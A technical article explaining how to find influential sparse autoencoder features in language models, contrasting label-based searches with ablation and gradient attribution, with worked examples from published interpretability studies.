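# Finding high-impact sparse autoencoder features when their meanings are vague

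## Sparse autoencoder features and the search for the ones that matter

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a language model as a sum of a few components from a very large set. Researchers call the set a dictionary and each component a feature or, in many papers, a latent. The raw activity is a list of numbers that nobody can read, but many features match something a person can name, such as Arabic script or strings of DNA letters. This has made SAEs a common tool in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks produce their outputs.

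A dictionary holds thousands or millions of features, but only a few are likely to matter much for any one behaviour of the model. People usually look for those few by searching the features' labels, which are short descriptions in words, but many labels are too vague for that. The alternative is to measure how each feature affects the model's output. Most of the difficulty is in doing this without using too much compute and in interpreting the results.

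### The internal state at a layer

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each token has a vector, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it. In the seven models for which *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) released SAEs, these vectors have between 2,048 and 5,120 entries. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an unembedding matrix to get a number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The larger a token's logit, the more likely it is to come next.

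The layers also contain neurons, units that each output one number. A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, in which case it is called polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron, out of 512 in a one-layer model, that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The usual explanation is superposition. A 512-dimensional space has room for at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions. A model can represent more properties than that if their directions overlap slightly, though this causes some interference. The interference stays low as long as few of the properties are present at the same time. In the model that Bricken and colleagues studied, the neuron that best corresponds to Arabic script responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and a token rarely belongs to two of those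 at once.

A shortage of room may not be the only reason neurons mix meanings. Bricken and colleagues consider a model with one on/off neuron and four equally likely situations, A to D, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts the token for A perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Because the mixed neuron gives a lower loss, training would favour it even where nothing forces meanings to share a neuron.

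### How an SAE encodes and decodes the state

An SAE works on the vector x of one token at one layer. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical paper on Google's SAEs for its Gemma 3 models, write its two steps as an encoding,

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

and a decoding,

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The SAE learns the matrices W and the vectors b in training. f(x) has one entry per feature, so it has far more entries than x. The entry for feature i is its activation, which measures how strongly the feature is present at this token. The function σ sets most entries to zero. Column i of W_dec is the feature's decoder direction, dᵢ. The reconstruction x̂ is a fixed vector plus f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …. Only active features, those with nonzero activations, contribute to this sum, so setting a feature to zero at a token where it is already inactive changes nothing.

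The choice of σ varies. Early SAEs used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. JumpReLU, the version in Gemma Scope 2, replaces everything below a threshold with zero and learns a separate threshold for each feature. TopK keeps the k largest entries and drops the rest. In the basic JumpReLU recipe, training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

where the first part is the squared distance between the state and its reconstruction and the second counts the active features. (The 2023 SAEs penalised the sum of the activations instead of the count, and Gemma Scope 2 mostly penalises distance from a target count.) The constant λ sets how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. As Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, explain, a high value discards information, while a low one leaves more features active and makes them harder to interpret.

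This loss has no term for the model's output. The SAE is trained to rebuild the state, regardless of how later layers use it. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that their features could in theory reflect patterns in the training text and have no role in the model. As an independent check, they used the features' effects on the output. The features they examined closely passed, although they had picked those features for being easy to analyse. McDougall and colleagues give a few of their SAEs a short extra round of training that does reward matching the model's output.

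The reconstruction also leaves out part of the state, and this difference between x and x̂, called the error term, is not small. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports measurements for two SAEs on layer 6 of Gemma-2-2B. The SAE with about 38 features active per token leaves 23% of the variance in the state unexplained, and the one with about 76 leaves 19%. The unexplained share also varies widely with depth. On the task prompts in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), it runs from 6% at layer 0 to 53% at layer 22, so a ranking of features at layer 22 leaves out more than half of the variation in the state.

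### Dictionary sizes and sparsity

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on their 512 neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Mosconi and colleagues, 2026) went up to 34 million features at a single middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from 2024. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* used an SAE with 2 million features, also at one middle layer, of GPT-4o's base model.

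Publicly available dictionaries are mostly smaller. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares open suites, listing dictionary sizes of 32,000 and 128,000 features for Llama Scope and 16,000 to 256,000 for the first Gemma Scope. *Qwen-Scope* covers dictionaries of 32,000 to 128,000 features, and Gemma Scope 2 reaches a million at four selected layers of each model.

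The number of features active at one token, which papers write as L0, has grown much less. Gemma Scope 2 targets values between 10 and 150, and the Qwen SAEs keep exactly 50 or 100, so well over 99% of a dictionary's features are inactive at any one token. Some features almost never activate. In the 4,096-feature dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most, 168 features never activated on 100 million examples, and another 292 activated on fewer than one in a million.

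### Labels, the logit lens, ablation and steering

A newly trained feature is just an index number and two sets of weights. To label it, researchers run a lot of text through the model, collect the passages on which the feature is most active, and ask a second language model to summarise what they have in common. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) did this with GPT-4 in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and listed the labels of the first five features in one arbitrarily ordered dictionary. One label is "legal terms and court case references", which is specific enough to search for. Another is "actions performed by a subject or object", which would fit nearly every verb in English. Each label was scored on how well it predicted the feature's activations on other text, and the second label scored slightly below zero.

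The feature with that second label is clearly vague. The term also covers features that have no label, or whose label fits only some of their activations or doesn't describe their effect on the output. This last group is easy to overlook because the label itself can be clear.

The logit lens interprets a feature through the model's output vocabulary and needs no sample text. It treats the feature's decoder direction as if it were the model's final state, multiplies it by the unembedding matrix and takes the highest-scoring vocabulary items as the feature's logit lens tokens. For the DNA feature in *Towards Monosemanticity*, these are fragments like AGT and GCC. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) gives a list for one feature at layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B that includes "freezer", "refrigeration" and "ice".

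This shortcut skips every layer between the SAE and the output. Bricken and colleagues note that it could overstate what a feature does even in a one-layer model. The feature's push towards a token may be negligible at the activations that occur in practice, or the feature may fire only where other features have already made that token very unlikely.

Liu and Deng tested this shortcut. They took features whose logit lens tokens form a coherent cluster, removed each one on the prompt that activates it most, and compared the change in its top token's logit with the change from removing a similar-sized feature without such a cluster. The coherent feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of the pairs, depending on the model and layer. So a coherent list is a sign of a larger effect, at least on the feature's strongest prompt. But most features have no such list. By the same criterion, only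 about a quarter qualify in the two Gemma 2 models, averaged over layers, while in Llama-3.1-8B the share rises from almost none in the early layers to over half in the last. These shares are rough because Liu and Deng chose the cut-off themselves.

Ablating a feature means setting its activation to zero, or to an average value, and letting the rest of the model run from the altered state. Steering with a feature means adding its decoder direction, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the model's state to change what the model writes.

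### Searching by effect

Suppose a model completes a sentence with a stereotyped gender, or switches to Chinese when the prompt is in English. An investigator chooses a set of prompts and a metric for the behaviour, such as the log-probability of a particular answer. A feature's ablation effect is the change in that metric when the investigator ablates the feature. The goal is to find the features in the dictionary with the largest ablation effects.

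This idea is about as old as SAEs for language models. In *Sparse Autoencoders*, a list of research ideas from September 2023, Logan Riggs names three ways to find features: by the input tokens that activate them, by the output logits that causally depend on them, or by the features in other layers that cause them or result from them. For the search by outputs, he assumes a dataset for some task and proposes to "remove each feature one at a time, and sort by greatest effect".

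His made-up example uses two sentences, "I'm Jane, and I'm a" and "I'm Dave, and I'm a". The token "Jane" activates features A and B, while "Dave" activates B and C. Both activate B, so B cannot explain why the completions differ. If A makes the model write "female", then setting A to zero should leave "male" and "female" equally probable, and adding A to the Dave sentence while subtracting the male direction should change its completion to "female". These tests don't require knowing beforehand what A means. Real activations have dozens of features active at each token, so they are likely to be less tidy than this example.

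The search through other features uses the same method with a different metric. Riggs takes a feature at layer 5, ablates the layer-4 features one at a time, and looks for the one that lowers the layer-5 feature's activation most. A feature for acronyms after an opening parenthesis depended on one feature for acronyms and another for the parenthesis.

Cunningham, Riggs and colleagues ran a version of the output search that same month. They had Pythia-410M complete sentences like "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", and ran it again on a variant that replaced Bob with a different name. They then copied feature activations from the variant into the original and measured how close the model's predictions came to those for the variant. An algorithm ordered the features, without using labels, by how much each one moved the predictions toward those for the variant, averaged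 over 50 sentences. A given amount of change took fewer SAE features than principal components, the directions that a standard statistical method finds in the same activations. The test covered only one small model and one sentence template, and the algorithm treated each feature's contribution as independent of the others, which may not be true.

Searching for features by their effect requires a behaviour that someone can measure. Labels can wait until there is a short list to read. Measuring each feature's effect directly takes a lot of compute. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses one SAE for each of the 26 layers of a Gemma model, with 425,984 features in all. About 10,700 to 31,100 of them differ in activation between the two versions of a single prompt. Removing those one at a time would take that many runs of the model for one example, which is the reason to estimate the effects with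 gradients instead.

Perhaps for that reason, much current practice starts by selecting features based on when they are active. *Qwen-Scope* describes two families of existing methods for finding features to steer with. One compares average activations between texts that show a property and texts that lack it, and the other relies on labels. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) write that their team at OpenAI had earlier started its search with the features whose activations differed most between two versions of a model.

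The difficulty with labels has the same cause. A label is based on the texts that activate a feature, whereas the feature's impact is its effect on the output once it is active. The two depend on different weights, since the encoder determines when a feature fires and the decoder direction determines what it adds. Liu and Deng argue that even an accurate description of the activating texts cannot specify how suppressing the feature changes the model's computation. Cunningham and colleagues had already observed that features late in a model are often best explained by their effect on the output, but the language model that wrote their labels was given no information about that effect. When they ablated a feature that fires on certain apostrophes, the logit for "s" fell the most. "Apostrophes" would be a fair label for this feature, but someone investigating why the model writes that "s" would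 have little reason to search for "apostrophes".

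## Searching by label, and why vague meanings make it unreliable

In a label search, the investigator writes down a concept, searches a labelled dictionary for it, keeps the plausible results, and tests those on the model. A keyword search for "bankruptcy" finds only labels that contain the word. A similarity search might also find "companies in financial distress", because it uses an embedding model to turn the query and every label into vectors, then returns the labels whose vectors are closest to the query's. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAEs from several laboratories and labels for their features, has a similarity search tool.

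The investigator checks what a feature does to the output only in the last step. Before that, they compare their own words with a language model's guess about when each feature fires.

### The Eiffel Tower search

For 24 hours in May 2024, Anthropic hosted a version of Claude online that it had steered with an SAE feature to bring the Golden Gate Bridge into its answers whatever the question. A later attempt to do the same with the Eiffel Tower in a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, went through a label search from start to finish.

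The model has 32 layers, and the published SAEs covered seven of them, from layer 3 to layer 27. The experimenters searched Neuronpedia and found candidate Eiffel Tower features in all seven. They then read the texts that activated each candidate most. They discarded features that seemed to be about Paris, towers or famous landmarks in general, and others that fired on fragments like "E" or "iff". This left 19 features: six in layer 3, three in layer 7, eight across layers 11 to 23, and two in layer 27.

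Searching by label worked well for finding features about the Eiffel Tower, but the labels gave no reason to expect a larger effect from one of the 19 than from another. The experimenters started with a feature in layer 15 because it was the only clear candidate there and, as a rule of thumb, middle layers tend to hold more abstract concepts.

Most of the effort went into testing. Weak steering had no visible effect, strong steering produced repetitive gibberish, and the strength that worked on one prompt failed on another. At the best strength the experimenters found, a judge model gave the answers 1.03 out of 2 for mentioning the tower and 0.78 for fluency. Instructing the unsteered model to mention the tower gave a fluency of 1.55. On a combined score that also counted how well the model followed instructions, the instruction got 1.67 and steering got 0.44. Adjustments such as a penalty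 on repetition helped somewhat. Steering with eight of the features at once was only marginally better than using one, possibly because the features were redundant.

### Where labels work well

The main advantage of a label search is that it takes little time or compute once the dictionary has been labelled. Labelling takes many calls to a language model, but only has to be done once. Each query then takes seconds and needs no test prompts, metric or run of the model being studied. *Qwen-Scope* argues that automatic labels let researchers organise very large numbers of features and quickly pick out candidates for steering.

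Labels also help when the search starts from a prompt. Templeton and colleagues mostly looked for features by running a prompt and inspecting which features fired, and they report that labels made this much more effective because each label worked like a variable name in a program. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active features were for the bridge itself, the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu. Without labels, these features would be identified only by index numbers, and someone would have to read a page of text to interpret each one.

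Searching by label works best for concrete concepts. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's results on Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs with about 32,000 features at each of the model's 32 layers. They found some labels that matched how the features behaved. A feature labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" fires on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and amplifying it changed the model's continuation of "My favorite drink is" from margaritas to coffee. Amplifying a feature labeled as relating to regret and mourning made the model continue "The best thing that ever happened to me was" with a sad story.

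General behaviours are harder to search for than specific concepts. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) argues that when a feature represents a general behaviour, it is very hard to work out the feature's function from the text fragments that activate it. This seems right, because those fragments don't name the behaviour in the way that text activating a feature for a bridge includes the bridge's name. If a feature represents a tendency to switch languages halfway through an answer, for example, a labelling model may describe only the Chinese characters in the text.

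A search can also return nothing because no single feature represents the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their 34-million-feature dictionary. Concepts that are rare in the training text are the most likely to be missing. Templeton and colleagues estimate that a dictionary would need around a billion working features to include one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. The model can still represent such a concept by combining more general features, but a search for the concept's name would probably not return them.

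### Four kinds of vague feature

Vagueness covers four different problems, and a better labelling model would fix only some of them.

Some features have no coherent meaning that anyone has found, but the labelling model usually writes a plausible label for them anyway. Ronge and colleagues found a feature at layer 15 with the label "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts" that is active on 96.67% of all tokens. Another, supposedly about accountability and oversight in institutions, is active on about 94%. Someone who searches for "climate change" will find the first feature but can't tell from its label that it fires on nearly every token. Checking how often a feature fires is an easy way to catch these cases.

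A feature with odd activations can still have a useful label. Ronge and colleagues also found features that fire far more strongly on the marker at the start of every text than on any ordinary word. The labels of two of these mention weight loss and monetary values, and steering with them often pushed the model towards those topics, though somewhat erratically.

Other features have a meaning, but their labels are too broad to identify it. One feature in the same collection is labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences". It responds to the word "exposure", the main thing these two topics share, including in a sentence about camera settings. When Ronge and colleagues suppressed the feature, the model stopped using "exposure" in a text about photography. The label would match searches about chemical safety or childhood influences, but probably not one about photography.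 A more careful labelling model, shown the sentence about camera settings, might well have identified the feature's meaning.

Broad labels also make features hard to tell apart. Across the 32 layers, more than 150 features have labels that mention coffee. Three of them have the same label, "references to coffee", yet they respond differently to the same text and have different effects in steering. Layer 18 alone has five coffee features, and Ronge and colleagues tested whether they could be told apart by their labels. For each label, they chose ten words or phrases that should fit it best, such as "Coffeehouse playlist" for the one about café culture. The intended feature was the most active of the five on only two of the five lists. One of the others, whose label is about drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", fires on "cup of poison" but not on the word "coffee" by itself.

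A label can also be accurate for a feature's strongest activations and wrong for the rest, since labelling models are mostly given the texts that activate a feature most. Templeton and colleagues measured this for four features chosen for their straightforward meanings. They took about 1,000 activations of each and had Claude 3 Opus rate how well the label fitted the text, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match. The labels fitted strong activations well and weaker ones less well. The strongest activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature are nearly all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones include other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. A feature for transit infrastructure activates weakly on mechanical instructions about which hole to put a part through.

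Templeton and colleagues aren't too worried about this, because the largest activations have the most impact on what the model does. That is a fair point about features in general, but it is less reassuring for someone investigating a particular behaviour, because the feature may never get near its maximum on their prompts. If the Golden Gate Bridge feature is weakly active on a question about Alcatraz and contributes a little to the answer, its label won't help anyone find it.

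One of the three features that Ronge and colleagues found with the label "references to coffee" actually responds to the token "coff", and therefore also to "coffin", which explains the coffin in their paper's title. When they suppressed this feature in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". It is hard to say how common such cases are, because they present selected examples and do not estimate a rate.

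Even a clear and correct label may not describe a feature's effect on the output. Two features in Claude 3 Sonnet have related labels but affect the output differently when amplified. One fires on security vulnerabilities, and amplifying it made the model write a program with a buffer overflow, a classic security flaw. The other fires on bugs in code, such as a misspelt variable or a division by zero, in several programming languages. Amplifying it made the model respond to correct code with an invented error message. Setting the bug feature to a large negative value made the model ignore a real bug and print the result that the correct code would have given. On a slightly different prompt, the model rewrote the code without the bug.

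Templeton and colleagues say explicitly that they could not tell from when the bug feature fires whether it affects the model's behavior, and that they needed separate steering experiments to find out.

### Scoring a label

Nobody can check millions of labels by hand, so researchers have a second language model, the judge, grade them. Cunningham and colleagues scored their labels by simulation, in which the judge uses the label to predict the feature's activation on each token of new text. Simulation takes a lot of compute, so tests that need less have become common. In detection, the judge uses the label to pick out which passages in a set make the feature fire. In fuzzing, certain words in each passage are marked, and the judge uses the label to decide whether the feature fires on those words.

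None of the three tests involves the feature's effect on the output, and interpretability is only weakly related to success in steering.

*FADE* (2025), a framework for evaluating labels, scores four qualities separately: clarity, responsiveness, purity and faithfulness. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) uses the same four measures and explains how they work. Clarity measures whether a language model can use the label to write new text that activates the feature. For responsiveness and purity, a judge rates how well various texts match the label, on a scale from 0 to 2, to test whether the matches correspond to the feature's activations. Only faithfulness tests the feature's effect on the model's output. The model writes text with the feature amplified or ablated, and the judge checks whether the amplified text matches the label more often.

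These measures can disagree. In *FADE*, two sets of labels for the same Llama model had similar clarity but very different purity. The paper also finds that labels derived from the output vocabulary do worse on the three activation measures but notably better on faithfulness. So choosing the labels with the best activation scores could discard those most informative about impact.

*CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) objects that using a language model as the judge makes scores vary between runs, adds the judge's biases and makes results hard to reproduce. Its alternative, which has no judge, runs pairs of contrasting stories about the same subject through the model and measures how sharply the SAE's features distinguish them. For two SAEs picked at random from a set of 48, this method agrees with an established benchmark about which is more interpretable 77% of the time, although Gulko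 et al. tuned one constant in the formula to improve that agreement. But it gives a single score for a whole SAE, so it can't be used to choose between two features in the same SAE.

### Features that stay silent on matching text

A good label score also doesn't measure how often a feature fails to fire on text that fits its label. The activating texts for a harmful-requests feature, for example, include only cases where it fired, so they can't confirm an investigator's natural assumption that it fires on harmful requests in general.

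Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured the failures directly in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each feature, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short passages that activate it and asked for new passages with the same properties. A feature's sensitivity is the share of ten new passages that activate it. The prompt contained no label, so a bad label couldn't lower the result. When they included labels in early trials, the new passages activated the features less often. They attributed this to labels that were too general and imprecise, which is some evidence about the quality of automatic labels.

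Their most detailed results come from an SAE with about a million features at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. From a sample of 10,000 features, 2,061 passed two filters. A feature had to fire often enough to supply 15 passages from 2 million tokens of text, and at least 90% of its passages had to keep activating it after being trimmed to a few words on either side of where it fired. Most of the 2,061 had high sensitivity. Of the 1,347 with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less.

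These are only 6% of the well-scored features, but their labels look as trustworthy as the rest. The correlation between interpretability and sensitivity was 0.24, so a high label score is weak evidence that a feature fires reliably. One known cause of unreliable firing is absorption, where a more specific feature fires in place of the general one.

The failures don't seem to be due to GPT-4.1-mini writing bad passages. Tian and colleagues had people compare 62 passages that had failed to activate a feature with passages that did activate it, without telling them which were which. The annotators rated 79% of the failures as indistinguishable from the activating examples, compared with 83% of genuine activating passages.

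Sensitivity also falls as dictionaries grow. Across 29 SAEs for the same layer, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. The decline remained after adjusting for how often features fire. It also appeared in smaller SAEs of seven designs, including the Matryoshka SAE, which was designed to avoid problems with scaling.

These averages probably make the dictionaries look better than they are, because the filters removed 51% of the sampled features at the smallest width and 79% at the largest. The removed features included the rare ones and those that depend on longer context, which someone studying an unusual behaviour may need.

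Gulko and colleagues found the opposite trend in interpretability, with scores rising as dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 features. Part of the rise could come from the scoring method, since the score depends on the single most responsive feature and a larger dictionary has more candidates. But both findings can be true, because each feature in a larger dictionary may have a narrower, more readable meaning while also missing more of the text that fits it. This would be a problem for label searches, since the labels would look better while each feature covered less of what its label describes.

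### Labels for an untrained network

If high label scores showed that an SAE had found something the model uses, scores should drop when the model has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the ordinary models and on several versions with random weights, some of which also had random embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens). They sampled 100 features from each SAE, had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model label them, and scored the labels by fuzzing.

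For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped at the layers they tested. In the smallest models, labels for the random versions scored lower than labels for the trained ones. As a control, they also ran the trained model with each token's embedding replaced by fresh random noise, so that no word had a consistent representation. The scores then fell to near chance, which shows that the scoring method can detect when there is nothing to describe.

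The likely explanation is that a random network still passes on structure from the text. If each word has a fixed vector, an SAE can find a feature that fires on "serendipitous", and a labelling model can describe it perfectly. Heap and colleagues found signs of this when they looked at how many tokens activated each feature. In the random models, features tended to fire on one or a few tokens at every depth. In the trained models, features in later layers were less tied to particular tokens, as expected of more abstract features. The fuzzing scores did not reflect this difference between the random and trained models.

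A random network predicts text very badly, so none of its features can help much with prediction, yet many of them still got good labels in Heap and colleagues' experiment. A high label score is therefore poor evidence that a feature matters for the model's behaviour. The experiment doesn't suggest that SAEs on trained models find nothing real, and Heap and colleagues don't conclude that.

### What a shortlist cannot recover

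Suppose that 20 features in a dictionary contribute to a behaviour, but only 8 of them have labels that name it. A label search returns 60 features, including those 8. Precision, the share of the results that are relevant, is 8 out of 60, or 13%. Recall, the share of the relevant features that the search found, is 8 out of 20, or 40%.

The investigator can fix the low precision by ablating each of the 60 features and dropping the 52 that have no effect on the metric. The 8 that remain all affect the metric, but recall is still 40%. Further testing of the shortlist can't recover the other 12 features because they were never on it.

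In a real search, the investigator also doesn't know that there are 20 features to find. They can see the 60 results and the 8 that pass the test, so they can calculate precision but not recall. The search can look successful because it found eight features that pass an ablation test, even if the feature with the largest effect is among the 12 it missed.

A looser query might help a little by finding features whose labels are broad but related, though the investigator would have more candidates to test. It would do little to find a feature with a missing label, or one whose label is accurate but about something else, like the apostrophe feature that promotes "s".

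## Measuring what each feature does: ablation and its gradient estimate

An investigator can measure the ablation effect of every feature that is active on the prompts, whether or not it has a label. The resulting ranking depends on several choices that people often make by default, such as what value replaces the feature's activation.

Estimating the effects from gradients avoids a separate run for each feature. The estimates are usually good for SAE features, but they can badly understate a feature's effect when that effect has levelled off.

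### The metric

The metric turns the model's output into a single number. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) studied how a small model picks a singular or plural verb after phrases like "The teacher", using the log-probability of "are" minus the log-probability of "is" as the metric. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) lists the probability of the correct token and the loss on the next token as other common choices.

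The choice of metric can determine whether a feature shows any effect. Suppose that ablating a feature lowers the logits of "is" and "are" by 2 each. Marks and colleagues' metric, the difference between the two logits, stays the same, but the log-probability of "is" falls because other words have become more likely. The logit difference is better for studying why the verb is singular, while the log-probability is better for studying why the model wrote a form of "to be".

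Some behaviours can't be measured from a single token. Dupre la Tour and Mossing studied misaligned answers, so they used the model's log-loss on a whole completion.

The sign of the effect also matters, because a feature supports the answer if ablating it lowers the metric and works against the answer if ablating it raises the metric. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example in which Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with a probability of 0.349. Ablating one feature raises this to 0.403. A ranking that kept only features supporting the answer would omit this one.

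### Zero, mean or swapped-in values

Let f be the feature's activation at a token, d its decoder direction and r the replacement value. Ablation changes the model's state from x to

x + (r − f)d

In zero ablation, r is 0. In mean ablation, r is the feature's average activation over a set of texts. In activation patching, r is the feature's activation on a second prompt, such as "The teachers" in place of "The teacher".

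Zero ablation measures the effect of the feature being active at all, mean ablation measures the effect of its activation differing from its mean, and patching measures the effect of its activation differing between the two prompts. A feature that is equally active on "The teacher" and "The teachers" has no effect under patching, even if the model could not produce a verb without it.

An experiment on Gemma-2-2B shows how far zero and mean ablation can disagree. It tested which of layer 12's attention heads, the parts of the layer that copy information between tokens, drives a feature at that layer that fires on the second occurrence of a repeated word. Setting the output of head 3 to zero cut the metric, the feature's own activation, by 57%, compared with 19% for head 0, 12% for head 6 and about nothing for head 2. Zero ablation therefore made this look like a simple circuit in which head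 3 drives the feature.

Then the experimenter replaced each head's output with its average over the same prompts. Ablating head 3 this way raised the feature's activation by 7%. Ablating head 2, which had ranked last under zero ablation, caused the largest change, a 14% rise. No ablation lowered the activation. This is one feature in one model, so the percentages are weak evidence, but the choice of replacement value determined whether there was a circuit to report.

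The likely reason is that a head's output is almost never exactly zero, so zeroing it removes both the part that varies with the text and a constant part that later computation relies on. This should matter less for SAE features, since most of them are normally zero. A feature that fires on one token in a thousand, with an activation of 10, has a mean of 0.01, so zero and mean ablation are nearly the same edit.

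The two edits differ for features that are active almost everywhere, like the "climate change" feature that fires on 97% of tokens. They also differ when the average comes from a narrow set of texts. When Marks and colleagues used mean ablation to test groups of features, they averaged over the task's own prompts, separately for each token position. A feature with an activation of 6 at the same position in every prompt has an average of 6 there, so mean ablation leaves it unchanged. Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged over a large distribution of prompts, so their mean ablation would change such a feature if it rarely fires elsewhere.

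### Which tokens to include

A feature can be active at several tokens of a prompt, so the investigator has to decide whether to treat it as one component or several. When every prompt followed the same template, Marks and colleagues treated a feature at the subject and the same feature at the verb as separate components, which let them see where in the sentence the feature mattered. When the prompts had no common template, they summed each feature's effects over all tokens and then averaged over prompts.

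Dupre la Tour and Mossing average over the tokens of a prompt instead of summing. This ranks features in the same order within one prompt, but it can change the ranking across prompts of different lengths, because a feature that matters at a single token counts for less in a long prompt than in a short one.

The effect of ablating a feature at all its tokens in one run may differ from the sum of the effects of ablating it at each token separately. If two tokens carry the same information, the model may be able to recover it when the feature is ablated at one of them, but not when it is ablated at both.

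### Keeping the error term

A careless ablation can also remove the error term, if the investigator replaces the state with the SAE's reconstruction minus one feature. Both removals then affect the metric, and removing the error term may well change it more, because the error term can hold much of the state.

The solution is to add the error term back at its original value. With ε = x − x̂, the edited state is

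x̂ − fd + ε = x − fd

so the investigator can subtract the feature from the original state and never run the model on the reconstruction. Guo and colleagues define all their edits this way.

Marks and colleagues also treat the error term as a component with its own effect on the metric, which shows how much of the behaviour the dictionary fails to cover. In their model, the errors accounted for only 1–15% of the variance, yet removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model. If the error term has a larger effect than any feature, a ranking of the features probably misses something important.

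### Averaging over prompts, and the size of the edit

A feature's effect varies between prompts. If ablating it raises the metric by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half, the average effect is 0, but the average absolute effect is 1. The signed average is better for finding features that consistently move the metric in one direction. The absolute average also finds features whose effects change direction between prompts, but random measurement errors add up in it instead of cancelling.

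Kramár and colleagues define a component's true contribution as the absolute value of its average effect. When they estimate that contribution with gradients, they average the absolute values of the individual effects instead, so that opposite effects don't cancel out and hide a component that deserves a closer look.

Researchers also have to decide whether to adjust for the size of the edit. Zero-ablating a feature with an activation of 8 moves the state further than ablating one with an activation of 1.5, if their decoder directions have equal length. In Guo and colleagues' example about Turkey, another feature ranked first in a search based on activations. Ablating it changed the state about four times as much as ablating the feature that raised the probability to 0.403, but barely changed the answer.

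Raw effects are the right measure of what a feature did on these prompts. Dividing them by the size of the edit shows which directions the model is most sensitive to, which may be more useful when choosing features to amplify. But a feature with a tiny activation can then rank highly even though it contributed almost nothing.

### What exact ablation costs

Under zero ablation, only active features need testing. With 100 features active per token and a prompt of 20 tokens, testing takes at most 2,000 runs of the model, however large the dictionary is. Testing each feature at all its tokens at once takes fewer runs, because many features are active at more than one token. Each run can start at the SAE's layer instead of the input, and many runs fit in one batch.

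For one layer and 50 short prompts, this comes to at most 100,000 partial runs, which is practical for a small model and tolerable for a medium-sized one. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured exact patching effects this way at two layers of GPT-2 Small. On 50 prompts, they found about 2,500 features per layer with non-negligible effects.

The number of runs grows quickly with longer texts and more layers. A transcript of 1,000 tokens has up to 100,000 active feature–token pairs at one layer. Fifty such transcripts and 26 layers would take up to 130 million runs. Each run takes even more compute if the model has to write a new answer for a judge to grade.

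Sparsity saves less computation with other replacement values. Patching requires testing features that are active on either prompt. Mean ablation sets inactive features to their average level, so strictly every feature in the dictionary needs a test at every token, although most of those effects will be very small. Dupre la Tour and Mossing have a similar problem because they measure how far the whole state points along a feature's decoder direction, which is rarely exactly zero. They judge that a separate run for each of about 2 million features would take too much compute.

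Testing features still takes much less compute than testing neurons, because only a few features are active on each token. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

### Estimating the effect from a gradient

Attribution replaces all these runs with a single calculation. Let m(f) be the metric as a function of one feature's activation at one token, with the rest of the state at that layer held fixed. A first-order Taylor expansion treats m as a straight line near the current activation:

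m(r) − m(f) ≈ (r − f) m′(f)

The left side is the ablation effect. On the right, the investigator already knows r and f and needs only the slope m′(f). Raising the activation by one unit adds d to the state, so the slope is g · d, where g is the gradient of the metric with respect to the state. The estimate for zero ablation is therefore

−f (g · d)

and for mean ablation, with f̄ as the average activation,

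−(f − f̄)(g · d)

A feature's attribution is the gradient along its decoder direction times minus its activation, or times minus the activation's difference from its average. One backward pass, the procedure that also computes gradients in training, gives the gradient g at every token. Multiplying g by the decoder matrix then gives the gradient along every feature's decoder direction, so the number of runs doesn't depend on the size of the dictionary.

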